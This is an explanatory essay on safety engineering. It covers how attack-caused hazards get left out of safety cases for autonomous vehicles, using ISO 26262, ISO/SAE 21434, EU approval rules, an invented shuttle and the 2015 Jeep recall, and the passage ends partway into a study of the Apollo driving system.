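# Linking security threats to hazard analysis in safety cases for autonomous systems

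## Safety cases, hazard analysis and threat analysis

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies that build or run railways, aircraft, chemical plants and driverless vehicles write safety cases to persuade regulators, and themselves, that a system should go into service. Much of the argument rests on hazard analysis. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the hazards and decide how much protection each one needs. In a threat analysis, other engineers, usually in another department, list what an attacker could do to the system and assess how bad the results would be.

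Hazard analysis and threat analysis overlap wherever an attack can injure someone. If a driverless bus brakes hard in fast traffic, the driver behind faces the same danger whether a software fault or an attacker's false signal triggered the brakes. A hazard that an attack can cause is a security-induced hazard, whether or not the safety engineers had already listed it. The safety and security teams tend to work to different standards and keep different records, so some of these hazards are missing from the safety case. The remedy is for both teams to record trace links, which are checkable connections between two items, such as an attack and a hazard. They keep these links in a document or database called the interface record.

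### Claims, argument and evidence

Netkachova and Bloomfield, in *Security Informed Safety*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion about the system. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, design documents, code analysis and experience in service. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. A claim without justification is an assumption. Top-level claims are usually too vague to test, so safety case writers break them into subclaims until evidence can support the lowest ones directly.

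Here is a fragment for an invented driverless shuttle, the running example from here on:

- Claim 1: The shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on its route at up to 40 km/h.
  - Claim 1.1: The risk that the shuttle fails to brake for a person in its path is acceptably low.
    - Claim 1.1.1: A separate collision monitor stops the shuttle in time if the main software misses the person. Evidence: track tests with dummies by day, at night and in rain.
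    - Claim 1.1.2: The monitor and the main software will not fail from the same cause. Evidence: a review of the sensors, power supplies and code that they share.
  - Claim 1.2: The list of hazards is complete. Evidence: the tables and minutes of the hazard analysis.

The full case has a claim like 1.1 for every hazard on the list. The top-level argument is that the shuttle as a whole is acceptably safe if the engineers have found every hazard and made the risk from each one acceptable. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, describe this hazard-by-hazard layout as a standard pattern and point out that it assumes all the hazards are known. The top-level argument therefore depends heavily on claim 1.2, that the engineers have found every hazard.

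Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for goals, strategies and evidence. The notation makes gaps easier to see, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that it gives little help in judging the quality of the evidence.

According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), manufacturers used to make their safety case by collecting the documents that the standards call for, but this no longer suffices for automated vehicles. Someone must also explain how the documents together show an absence of unreasonable risk. Writing this reasoning down lets reviewers check it. For example, in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) studied driverless delivery vans that follow instructions from a central computer to move around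 a depot. They require a van to stop if it loses contact for more than three seconds, reasoning that at 15 mph it covers 10 metres in that time, which is as far as its own sensors reach. At that speed a van actually covers about 20 metres in three seconds. The requirement looks sensible, but its justification is wrong, and a reviewer can find the error only because the paper states the reasoning.

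### Hazard analysis, step by step

Carmakers follow a procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that the standard covers only injury to people caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, not damage to the car.

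Manufacturers rarely publish a HARA, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) contains a complete one. It covers an unmanned truck that follows road crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways to shield them from traffic. One entry in the HARA shows all the steps.

The analysts start with a function, here braking, and ask how it could go wrong, usually with a list of guidewords. *SaSeVAL* (Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues, 2021), a method for deriving security tests from safety goals, uses eight: no, unintended, too early, too late, less, more, inverted and intermittent. Applying "unintended" to braking gives a malfunction in which the truck brakes as hard as it can without a command. The analysts then choose a driving situation, because how dangerous a malfunction is may depend on where it happens.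 In this entry, a human is driving the truck to the worksite in a line of traffic at up to 90 km/h, and the vehicle behind runs into it. The automation is idle, but it can still cause the malfunction because it has access to the brakes.

Three ratings follow.

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). The team chose S2, on the assumption that the people behind wear seat belts and brake by instinct, so that the collision happens at medium speed.
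- Exposure, which measures how often the situation arises, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). The truck drives to every job by road, hence E4.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The team chose C3, assuming a gap of 35 metres, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s² by the vehicle behind.

With those last figures, a driver at 90 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 90 metres to stop. If the truck ahead slows at 7 m/s², its stopping distance plus the gap is about 80 metres, so the vehicles collide. If it slows at only 4 m/s², the total is about 113 metres, which gives the driver enough room to stop. In the same HARA, the entry for this gentler braking is rated C2.

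The three numbers then give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the development work must be. Schildbach adds them up; 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Any lower total, or any rating of zero, means "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary good engineering practice is enough. Unintended hard braking scores 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, so it gets ASIL C, and the gentler version gets ASIL B.

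The last step is to write a safety goal, in this case that the truck must not apply its anti-lock brakes unintentionally. Engineers write at least one goal for every hazardous event rated above QM and derive all later safety requirements from these goals, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes.

ASIL ratings are less exact than they look. Stolte and colleagues say their severity and controllability ratings rest purely on expert opinion, and they warn that relying on expert knowledge alone can lead a team to miss scenarios. The ratings also depend heavily on where the vehicle runs and how fast. For the depot vans, Pandey and colleagues rate the goal of detecting obstacles and avoiding collisions at QM when the vans stay below 10 mph and the depot keeps people out of their way, but at ASIL B when the vans travel at 10 to 25 mph with people walking about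 freely. Removing the driver also raises ratings. Schildbach expects controllability in highly automated vehicles to be rated C3 in almost every case, since the person inside may be unable to do anything.

### Threat analysis, step by step

The security counterpart to hazard analysis is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) goes through the standard's worked example about headlamps in full.

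A TARA begins with an asset, something that needs protection. In the example, the asset is the message used to switch the headlamps on or off. The analysts ask what happens if the asset loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the lamp message, the relevant property is integrity. Its loss leads to a damage scenario, a bad outcome for road users, in which the headlamps go out while the car is travelling at medium speed at night and the car hits a tree.

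The threat scenario describes what an attacker compromises and what damage follows. Here, a false message replaces the genuine one and switches the lamps off. The attack path is the sequence of steps that could cause this. In outline, the attacker gains control of the car's navigation unit, which has external wireless connections, and sends false commands from there through an internal gateway to the switch that powers the lamps.

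Two ratings determine the risk. Impact has four levels, from negligible to severe, and analysts assess it separately for safety, money, operation and privacy. The collision with the tree is severe for safety. Feasibility, also with four levels, expresses how easily an attacker could complete the path, and in the example it is medium. The standard's sample matrix turns the pair into a risk value from 1 to 5:

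| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The false lamp message is rated 4. A second threat in the same example, which leaves the lamps stuck on low beam, has moderate operational impact and low feasibility, and is rated 2.

The standard lets analysts choose how to rate attack feasibility and offers three example methods. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes the most detailed, which awards points for the effort an attack requires. Elapsed time scores from 0 for a day or less to 19 for more than six months. Expertise scores up to 8, inside knowledge of the product up to 11, a difficult window of opportunity up to 10 and special equipment up to 9. A higher total means a harder attack and so lower feasibility. A total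 of 13 or less counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low and 25 or more as very low. For example, an attack that takes an expert (6) up to a month (4), with restricted product information (3), moderate access (4) and standard equipment (0), scores 17, which is medium. When several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, analysts can apply the rating of the most feasible path to all of them. The company then decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it.

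The choice of method can change the rating. Marques and colleagues re-rated the false lamp message with their own scheme, which takes its scores from a public catalogue of attack patterns, and got a 3 instead of the 4 in the standard's example.

Security engineers rate the impact of safety damage in a TARA using criteria from ISO 26262, so they and the safety engineers measure injury in much the same way. The safety engineers then assess how often the dangerous driving situation arises and whether anyone could still avoid the harm, while the security engineers assess how hard the attack would be.

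### Failure conditions, monitors and independence

Aircraft engineers use a different vocabulary, based on the failure condition, which is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people aboard. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Each class from minor upwards has a maximum allowed probability. A major failure condition should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. No single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is.

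Designers meet such targets largely with monitors, which are components that watch other components and trigger a safe response when they detect a fault. Nigam and colleagues give the example of an airbag that could inflate without cause. To prevent this, the designers add a voter that compares several separate signals, such as those from the crash sensor and a gyroscope, before it lets the airbag inflate.

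A monitor helps only if it keeps working when the component it watches has failed. The claim that two components will not fail from the same cause is an independence claim, and many calculations of failure probability depend on it. Suppose a main computer and its monitor each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. If both rely on one power supply that fails once in a million hours, that chance is at least 1 in a million, which is 10,000 times higher.

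The FAA defines a "single failure" to include any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. Similarly, Schildbach explains that ISO 26262 allows two redundant components to meet a strict ASIL together, with each developed to a lower one, provided they are sufficiently independent. Independence is hard to establish for software because separate teams writing programs for the same purpose are likely to make the same errors.

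Both schemes are designed for accidental causes. Under the FAA's guidance, engineers assessing a failure condition must account for external events such as icing, lightning and bird strikes, but the guidance explicitly excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. An attacker who can reach both a component and its monitor could make both fail, and failure statistics do not cover this kind of common cause.

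### Why safety and security grew apart

Netkachova and Bloomfield distinguish safety, which protects the environment from the system, from security, which protects the system from the environment. The two professions developed separate regulations, standards and cultures around these aims. Safety engineers trace accidents back through combinations of faults and can often assign a failure rate to each hardware fault. Security engineers draw attack trees, but they have no comparable rate for a person's decision to attack. Nigam and colleagues even say that the usual quantitative safety evaluations stop making sense once attacks are considered.

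The main safety and security standards for road vehicles appeared a decade apart, which widened the gap between the two fields. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025) dates the first edition of ISO 26262 to 2011 and ISO/SAE 21434 to 2021. In between, *Safety and Security Co-Engineering and Argumentation Framework*, by Martin, Bramberger and colleagues, found that the safety standard and the security guidebook of the time addressed each other only in informative passages, which suggest cooperation without requiring it. Some specialists saw little wrong with this separation. In 2018 Schildbach called security "largely orthogonal" to functional safety and concluded that engineers could tackle it independently, but also described it as increasingly important to the safety of connected vehicles.

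For a long time, many engineers also left attackers out of the safety case because they thought attackers could not reach their systems. Some systems ran on purpose-built hardware and software, and engineers assumed nobody would write malicious code for them. Others had an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks. Netkachova and Bloomfield reject both assumptions and say the air gap is often a myth, because connections appear that nobody designed. Two events in 2015 did much to change engineers' minds. Researchers took remote control of functions in a Jeep Cherokee, and Martin and colleagues list the brakes among the systems exposed. In December, an intrusion into Ukrainian power companies disconnected 30 substations and cut off power to 80,000 customers.

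Netkachova and Bloomfield acknowledge that such attacks were rare. They also dispute a well-known 2013 claim that a phone could hijack an airliner. The demonstration ran on a flight simulator, and they think it would not have worked on certified flight systems. Their case for combining the two disciplines does not depend on attacks being common. A safety case claims that the risk from each hazard is acceptable, and that claim is unfounded if a whole class of causes was never considered. *Impact of security on safety*, part of the guidance on robots and autonomous systems from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, likewise advises engineers to consider attacks throughout the safety work because they can cause hazards. Vehicle approval rules in many countries now also require a cybersecurity risk assessment.

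### The shuttle

The invented shuttle carries up to twelve passengers, some of them standing, around a fixed loop of public streets at up to 40 km/h. There is no driver aboard. It has these parts:

- Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
- Perception software, which turns the sensor data into a list of road users and obstacles with their positions and speeds.
- A planner, which chooses the path and speed and commands the steering, motor and brakes.
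- A collision monitor on its own computer. It reads the lidar directly, without going through the perception software, and can force an emergency stop whatever the planner commands.
- Satellite positioning and a stored map, from which the shuttle works out which lane it is in.
- A remote assistance link. When the shuttle is stuck, say behind a parked van, a person in a control room can approve a way round. That person never steers.
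- Over-the-air updates, which deliver new software and maps to all the computers, the monitor's included.

If the shuttle cannot continue, for example because it has lost the remote link, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a safe stop. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) lists a safe and comfortable stop after a lost connection among the vehicle-side functions. Real shuttles have comparable safeguards. *WATonoBus* (2023) describes a field-tested autonomous shuttle whose safety is monitored in real time and whose safety goals come from a formal analysis of possible failures.

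The shuttle's safety team applied the guidewords to braking, steering and speed control and identified three hazards. Both the shuttle and the ratings are invented.

| Hazard | Situation rated | Ratings | ASIL | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: failure to brake for a road user | A pedestrian steps out ahead | S3, E4, C3 | D | Detect road users in the path and stop in time |
| H2: a sudden stop in a dangerous place | Traffic follows closely on a busy road | S2, E4, C3 | C | Prevent unintended emergency stops |
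| H3: leaving the mapped lane | Traffic approaches in the next lane | S3, E4, C3 | D | Keep the shuttle within its lane |

Stolte and colleagues rated obstacle detection on their motorway truck at only QM, because people can step out of the way of a vehicle doing 12 km/h. The shuttle's designers cannot count on that at 40 km/h, so H1 gets the top level, ASIL D. Stolte's team first rated lane-keeping ASIL D as well, then added a separate limit on the steering angle so that the truck could only drift slowly into traffic, giving other drivers time to react. The ASIL D requirement moved to the limit, and lane-keeping dropped to ASIL B. The shuttle has no such limit, so H3 stays at ASIL D.

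H1 and H2 conflict because the emergency stop that protects a pedestrian can, at the wrong moment, put the shuttle in the path of a lorry or throw a standing passenger to the floor. Schildbach criticises ISO 26262 for tacitly assuming that a vehicle is safe once a faulty function has been switched off, which holds for a driver's assistance system but not for a vehicle with nobody to take over. The shuttle's team recognised this and gave the sudden stop its own entry. They considered how each function might fail, but nobody from the security department took part.

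## How attack-created hazards are left out of safety cases

The shuttle's list of three hazards might be complete even without the security department's help, but a reader cannot tell from the safety case. Attacks are usually missing because a definition excludes them or because another department has dealt with them in a file that the safety engineers do not read. Teams rarely leave them out deliberately. A reviewer can find most of these omissions from the documents alone, without knowing how to carry out an attack.

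### Definitions with no attacker in them

Every hazard analysis depends on a definition of what counts as a cause. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, is a useful example because its definitions are short and public. Article 2 defines functional safety as the "absence of unreasonable risks under the occurrence of hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour". Malfunctioning behaviour means that a component or system fails or does something its designers did not intend. Operational safety covers hazards that arise without a system fault. These may come from functional insufficiencies such as a missed detection, disturbances such as fog, or reasonably foreseeable misuse and errors by the people on board and other road users.

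Neither definition mentions a deliberate attack. How much this matters depends on what the attacker changes:

- Someone alters the planner's software so that the shuttle steers badly. The designers did not intend this behaviour, so a generous reader can call it a malfunction.
- Someone makes the lidar register an obstacle where there is none, and the collision monitor stops the shuttle. Nothing has broken, but false detection is one of the Commission's own examples of a functional insufficiency.
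- Someone sends the shuttle a false approval to drive round a parked van. The link, the planner and the brakes all work as designed, and the sender is neither a passenger nor a road user.

The false approval does not fit either definition well. An analyst could stretch "functional insufficiency" to cover a link that accepts false messages, but the wording does not suggest that reading.

In an annex on how authorities assess the vehicle, the Commission requires the manufacturer's analysis to cover intentional tampering and cybersecurity threats to safety, but leaves the threats to a separate analysis under UN Regulation No 155, the international cybersecurity regulation for vehicles. A team that builds its hazard list from Article 2 can therefore satisfy both definitions without considering an attacker, relying on the other analysis to do so. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission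 Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed three definitions in Article 2, but not these two.

A reviewer can check for this in a few minutes by listing the causes of hazards that the safety case's scope statement covers. If the list contains only failures, insufficiencies and misuse, the reviewer should pick one deliberate act, such as the false approval, and ask which document deals with it and how the result gets back to the hazard list.

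### Correct functions at the wrong moment

Engineers build many hazard lists from a parts list, asking how each component can fail and following the effects through the system. This works well for component failures, but it misses accidents in which no component fails.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy describes an attack-created hazard on an experimental vehicle that makes an emergency stop when its advanced cruise control fails. The analysts added malicious acts to the possible causes of each hazard and assumed an attacker with expert knowledge of the system. They found that false data sent to the planner could apply the emergency brake at a moment that suited the attacker. The brake would be working correctly, but the vehicle could stop in the centre of a junction, which the analysts noted could be hazardous.

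Safe responses are especially easy to overlook as hazards because engineers think of them as remedies. In *Safety and Security in Automated Driving*, a Shostack + Friends Blog commentary on a white paper from a dozen vehicle makers and suppliers, the blogger was surprised to find an emergency stop among the "minimal risk" manoeuvres. The blogger wrote that an emergency stop may well reduce risk in some circumstances, but that the white paper also lists a separate "safe stop".

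The shuttle's team avoided this mistake with the sudden stop (H2), but not with the minimal risk manoeuvre, which the shuttle performs whenever it loses its remote link. An attacker who can interrupt the link can choose where the shuttle stops, which an accidental loss would leave to chance, or stop every shuttle in the fleet at once. The European Commission requires the manoeuvre to end in the safest possible place, which on a narrow street may still be a traffic lane, and to aim for braking of no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure.

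Approval tests may not expose the problem. The authority verifies the safety concept by simulating a fault in an individual unit and checking how the vehicle reacts. It also tests some scenarios with lost connections, but the Commission does not tell it to look for the place where losing a connection would be worst.

This omission is usually visible in the hazard table. Every cause listed is something broken, and functions such as the emergency stop or the door release have no rows. The shuttle's table has no row for doors, although the Commission requires that any remote operator in the safety concept be able to open them.

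### Threats closed in the security file

Suppose the shuttle's security team does consider the false approval. The parked van blocks the shuttle's sensors, so the shuttle relies on the person in the control room to know whether the way is clear. A false approval could send it head-on into traffic. The team rates the impact severe but the feasibility very low, because the link is well protected. In the sample matrix of ISO/SAE 21434, that combination gives a risk value of 2 out of 5, so the company retains the risk and closes the entry.

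Closing the threat because the attack is difficult may be sound security work, but it also removes the only record of the hazard. The hazard is a property of the vehicle, however feasible the attack is. The shuttle will pull out on any wrong approval, including an honest mistake by a tired assistant. In a HARA, the difficulty of the attack would not affect the hazard's severity or controllability ratings.

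The feasibility rating may not stay accurate either. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy points out that once a vehicle is on sale, nothing stops an adversary from buying one, learning how it works and trying out attacks on it.

To find hazards lost in this way, a reviewer can ask the security team for every threat with a severe or major safety impact, including closed entries and those with low risk values. The security and safety teams need to discuss any listed threat that has no hazard number.

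### A certificate in place of an argument

On the application form for EU approval, the European Commission asks manufacturers to explain, under "Safety concept", how the design keeps the vehicle safe during faults and disturbances. But under "Cyber security and software update", it asks mainly for approval numbers, certificate numbers and software identification.

An approval form can reasonably record security as a certificate number, since security has its own approval process. Regulation No 155, from the UN body UNECE, provides for a certificate covering the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system and has an annex of threats and corresponding mitigations. Attack-created hazards are left out when a safety case copies the form, so that its entry for attacks on the brakes is just a certificate number.

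A certificate of this kind supports the claim that the company has a working procedure for managing cybersecurity risks. For H2, the shuttle's case needs a claim about the vehicle, that the risk of someone causing a sudden stop is acceptably low. To connect the two claims, the author must show that the procedure identified this threat, that engineers chose a defence against it and that the defence works on this shuttle. A reviewer can check whether the case contains any argument for H2 by ignoring the certificate number and reading what remains under the hazard.

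Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018) warn in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* that a product can be approved under a safety standard and still have security weaknesses that could cause an accident. They attribute this to standards that give too little guidance on how safety and security depend on each other, and to companies' tendency to concentrate on getting approval, rather than to poor work by the safety or security team.

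### Hazards on the list and hazards in the world

A summary of the shuttle's safety case might state that the team has mitigated 100% of identified hazards. That would still be true if the team had overlooked H3, because it would have mitigated both of the hazards it did identify. It would also be trivially true if the team had identified no hazards.

A busy reader can easily miss the word "identified" and think the team has dealt with every hazard. That much stronger claim includes claim 1.2 of the shuttle's case, that the list is complete, which the percentage does not measure. The percentage also discourages the team from searching for more hazards, because finding a fourth would lower its score to 75% until the team had dealt with it.

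The reviewer should check the percentage's denominator. If it is the team's own list, the figure measures only progress through that list. The reviewer should be equally suspicious of the evidence that the list is complete. For claim 1.2, this evidence consists of the tables and minutes of the hazard analysis, so it comes from the same meetings that produced the list.

The reviewer can compare the hazard list with the threat list, which different people drew up, but the comparison needs trace links between threats and hazards. Suppose the safety case claims that the hazard list covers every threat that could injure someone. Without trace links, no finding can contradict this claim, because the author can answer that one of the hazards covers whatever threat the reviewer raises. For example, if the reviewer points out that an attacker could stop the shuttle by interrupting the remote link,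 the author can reply that this is covered by H2, a sudden stop.

If the teams have recorded a link from that threat to H2, the reviewer can compare the two entries. H2 concerns traffic following closely on a busy road, and its severity rating of S2 assumes a collision from behind. The threat could leave the shuttle standing across a junction, where a lorry might hit it from the side. So either the link is wrong or H2 needs a second situation with its own rating. Recording links also lets a reviewer list the threats that aren't linked to any hazard, but it can't reveal a hazard that is missing from both analyses.

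### The 2015 Jeep recall

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could control functions in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee from miles away, as Matthews (2015) reported in *Jeep Hack*. They reached the car through its entertainment unit. According to SecurityWeek, the effects they demonstrated included killing the engine and disabling the brakes.

The manufacturer, FCA, recalled 1,416,903 vehicles in the United States, according to its updated filing with the regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017). FCA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that 38% of the vehicles had been through the recall by October 2015 and 98.6% by July 2017. A further recall in August 2015, listed under *Radio software security vulnerabilities* (2015), covered 7,810 Jeep Renegades.

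No one is known to have been harmed. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened its own inquiry, it had no complaints or reports of crashes or injuries on file, only the researchers' demonstration (*Investigation RQ 15-004*, 2015). FCA said at the time that none of its vehicles had ever been unlawfully hacked remotely in the real world (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*).

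The demonstration contradicted several assumptions that safety engineers commonly make. In these vehicles, a weakness in the radio's software could give an outsider access to vehicle control systems. Engineers recognize loss of braking as a hazard, but they look for its causes in the braking system, and a radio seems harmless because nobody is hurt when it stops working. A weakness in shared software is also present in every car from the start, whereas engineers expect failures to affect different cars at different times, as worn parts do.

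The system boundary was also in the wrong place, because the cars' safety depended on the mobile network provider's settings. FCA offered a software update on 16 July, but owners had to install it or visit a dealer. The network provider removed the long-range danger for the whole fleet with a change on 22 July. According to FCA, some risk remained within about 30 metres of the vehicle for the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to a mobile hotspot.

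FCA's filing also contains two of the arguments that lead to hazards being left out of safety cases. The company wrote that it had not determined that the vulnerability was a legal "defect", and that it was recalling the vehicles to protect its customers. (In *Important Safety Recall*, a letter to owners, FCA did declare a safety defect, in the wording that US recall rules prescribe, and said that a crash could happen without warning.) FCA also stressed that the attack had been hard, requiring extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code.

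All of that may be true, and it would have counted heavily in a threat analysis. The points method of ISO/SAE 21434 postdates the recall, but it shows roughly how heavily. If "a long time" means more than six months, the attack scores 19 points for time and 6 for an expert attacker. The total of 25 puts it in the lowest feasibility class, even without points for physical access. With a severe impact, the sample matrix then gives a risk value of 2, the same as for the headlamps stuck on low beam.

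The recall does not show that FCA's safety engineers had missed the hazard. Their hazard analysis is not public, and they may have considered such an attack and judged it too unlikely.

### How common the omissions are

Nobody appears to have counted how many real safety cases leave out hazards that an attacker could create. The claim that such omissions are common rests on readings of the standards, a few trials and the opinions of specialists.

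In 2018, Hänninen and colleagues found that safety standards differed in how they covered security. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, recommended analysing reasonably foreseeable malicious acts. The railway standards excluded security, apart from protection against unauthorised access. ISO 26262, by their account, did not mention security. Their commentary covered only a handful of standards and used no systematic method, and some of the standards have changed since.

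*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports similar, more recent opinions from a seminar attended by industry engineers, academics and a US accident investigator. The participants agreed that ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No 155 offer no clear method for including security risks in a safety assessment, and that companies have made up their own. They also said that safety and security teams often work in isolation from each other. The report does not attribute statements to individuals, so readers cannot tell how many participants were speaking from experience of real safety cases. Safety cases may also include attack-created hazards even without a clear method for identifying them.

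The most direct evidence comes from a trial by Hänninen and colleagues on a system of vehicles being developed to carry material through an underground mine. Operators above ground can drive some of the vehicles remotely, for instance while dangerous gases linger after blasting. The researchers first did a preliminary hazard analysis under a machinery safety standard. They then added people who might mean harm, and the interfaces those people might use, to the system description and extended the analysis. They found new hazards "quite easily", along with new ways of reaching a hazardous state. They say the ordinary analysis would have missed these because the root causes were not failures.

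We would expect that result if scope definitions cause omissions. But the article doesn't report how many hazards were identified before or after the method was applied, and the same researchers designed and tried the method. Analyzing any system a second time tends to reveal new hazards, so part of the gain may not have come from considering attackers. Having a separate team repeat the ordinary analysis would have shown how much of it did not.

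*Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017), a survey of the research literature, searched five databases but included only methods that consider both accidental and deliberate causes and that someone had applied to at least one example. A survey with those criteria can describe how combined methods work, but not how often companies do without them. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) describes safety assurance and security assurance as predominantly independent, with little interaction during development, but this too is a general judgement.

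Confidentiality makes it difficult to count how many threats with a severe safety impact have no matching hazard. Under the EU rules, the supporting hazard analysis is not part of the documentation package the manufacturer gives the authority. The European Commission lets the manufacturer keep the analysis confidential and open it for inspection, possibly only at the manufacturer's premises, and the authority then makes spot checks. Outside researchers mostly see prototypes and invented examples, which may be better or worse than commercial cases. An approval authority could do the count on a sample of approved vehicles.

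The reasons attack-created hazards are left out of safety cases are well documented and probably widespread, but how often this happens is unknown, so any percentage would be a guess.

### Whether separate security work is enough

Some engineers would say that these hazards are already recorded outside the safety case, because a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) rates the impact of each threat on safety. A gateway that blocks a false braking command protects passengers equally well whichever department documented the reason for it. The European Commission also requires manufacturers to maintain effective communication channels between their safety and security departments.

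Wolschke and colleagues describe a procedure for cross-checking the results of the safety and security analyses, based on the draft of ISO/SAE 21434. After a first evaluation, the security experts collect the damage scenarios they assume are related to safety. The safety experts then systematically compare these with the hazardous events in the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). The damage scenarios help to complete the list of hazards, and the HARA's driving situations make the damage scenarios more precise.

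A company that does this thoroughly answers most of the criticism, and a safety case can rely on its security work. But Czekster cautions that someone still needs to check whether manufacturers are adopting the standards. The work is also laborious. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) cites interviews with 15 practitioners who lacked automated tools for threat analysis and found the available threat catalogues unsatisfactory.

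The cross-check also has a weakness at its first step, because the security experts decide alone which damage scenarios concern safety. They will pass on a false braking command, but they are likely to rate an interrupted remote link as an operational problem that only delays passengers, and so not pass it on. To recognize the danger, they would need to know that the shuttle stops when the link drops and consider where it might stop.

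## Starting from known hazards and finding the attacks that could cause them

Security experts can look for attacks that could injure someone by starting from the safety team's list of hazards. They take each safety goal from the HARA, treat its violation as a damage scenario in the TARA, and look for attack paths that lead to it. ISO/SAE 21434 allows this because it prescribes no particular method for finding attack paths. Marques and colleagues explain that analysts can work down from a threat scenario or up from known weaknesses in the system.

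For the shuttle's H1, the safety goal is to detect road users in the path and stop in time. The damage scenario is a violation of this goal: the shuttle hits a pedestrian it should have stopped for. The analysts then ask what an attacker would have to change to cause that collision. One target is the list of road users that the perception software sends to the planner, so "an attacker removes a pedestrian from the list" becomes a threat scenario. The analysts can record its trace link to H1 immediately because they derived the threat from H1.

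*On Computer-Aided Techniques for Supporting Safety and Security Co-Engineering* (2019) notes that the car and aircraft guidelines of the time recommended that safety and security teams exchange information but did not specify what to exchange or how.

### Safety goals as security goals

Förster, Loderhose and colleagues (2019), in *Safety goals in vehicle security analyses*, proposed a method that fits into an existing TARA. They add the safety goals from the HARA to the TARA's existing security goals and analyse them all in the same way. They judge how feasible it is to violate a safety goal by using attack potential, a measure of the effort an attack takes. The measure comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, and the points method in ISO/SAE 21434 works on the same principle. They judge the harm by using the safety experts'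 severity and controllability ratings from the HARA, so the security team does not have to estimate injuries itself. They applied the method to an automated emergency braking system and concluded that it made the security analysis more complete and more accurate.

Their risk metric leaves out exposure, the third HARA rating. This is sensible because exposure measures how often a dangerous situation arises by chance, and an attacker may be able to wait for one. For example, a sudden stop on a railway crossing might be rated S3, E1 and C3, which gives only ASIL A because vehicles are rarely there.

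The severity and controllability ratings may also change when the cause is an attack rather than a fault. Lisova, Čaušević and colleagues, in *A Systematic Way to Incorporate Security in Safety Analysis*, analysed unintended acceleration on a motorway with both causes. As a fault, they rated it S3, E4 and C1, which is ASIL B. They chose C1 because the driver can brake, slow the car through the clutch or switch off the engine. For an attack, they raised the severity to "S3+", a level not in ISO 26262, because a remote attack could affect several vehicles at once. They also found controllability hard to assess, since the attacker might stop the driver from regaining control in these ways. If the controllability rating rose to C3, the same hazard would be ASIL D. Someone should therefore check the assumptions behind a HARA rating before the security team copies it. The shuttle's hazards are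 already rated C3, but its ratings assume an accident involving one shuttle, not the whole fleet.

Förster and colleagues use safety goals to identify assets, the parts of the vehicle that need protection, but a goal such as "detect road users in the path and stop in time" does not specify any computers or messages. In *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology*, Dantas, Barner and colleagues (2022) adopted much of this method but wrote that they did not see how to get from safety goals to software functions, messages and hardware. They started from the causes of each hazard instead.

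### The Apollo study

Dantas and colleagues tried their approach on Apollo, an open-source driving system that developers have used in autonomous taxis and buses. Apollo has more than 500,000 lines of code, and the researchers read the relevant parts by hand to build a model of 61 software components, the messages that pass between them, and the computers and networks that carry those messages. The computers and networks in the model followed current trends in car design.

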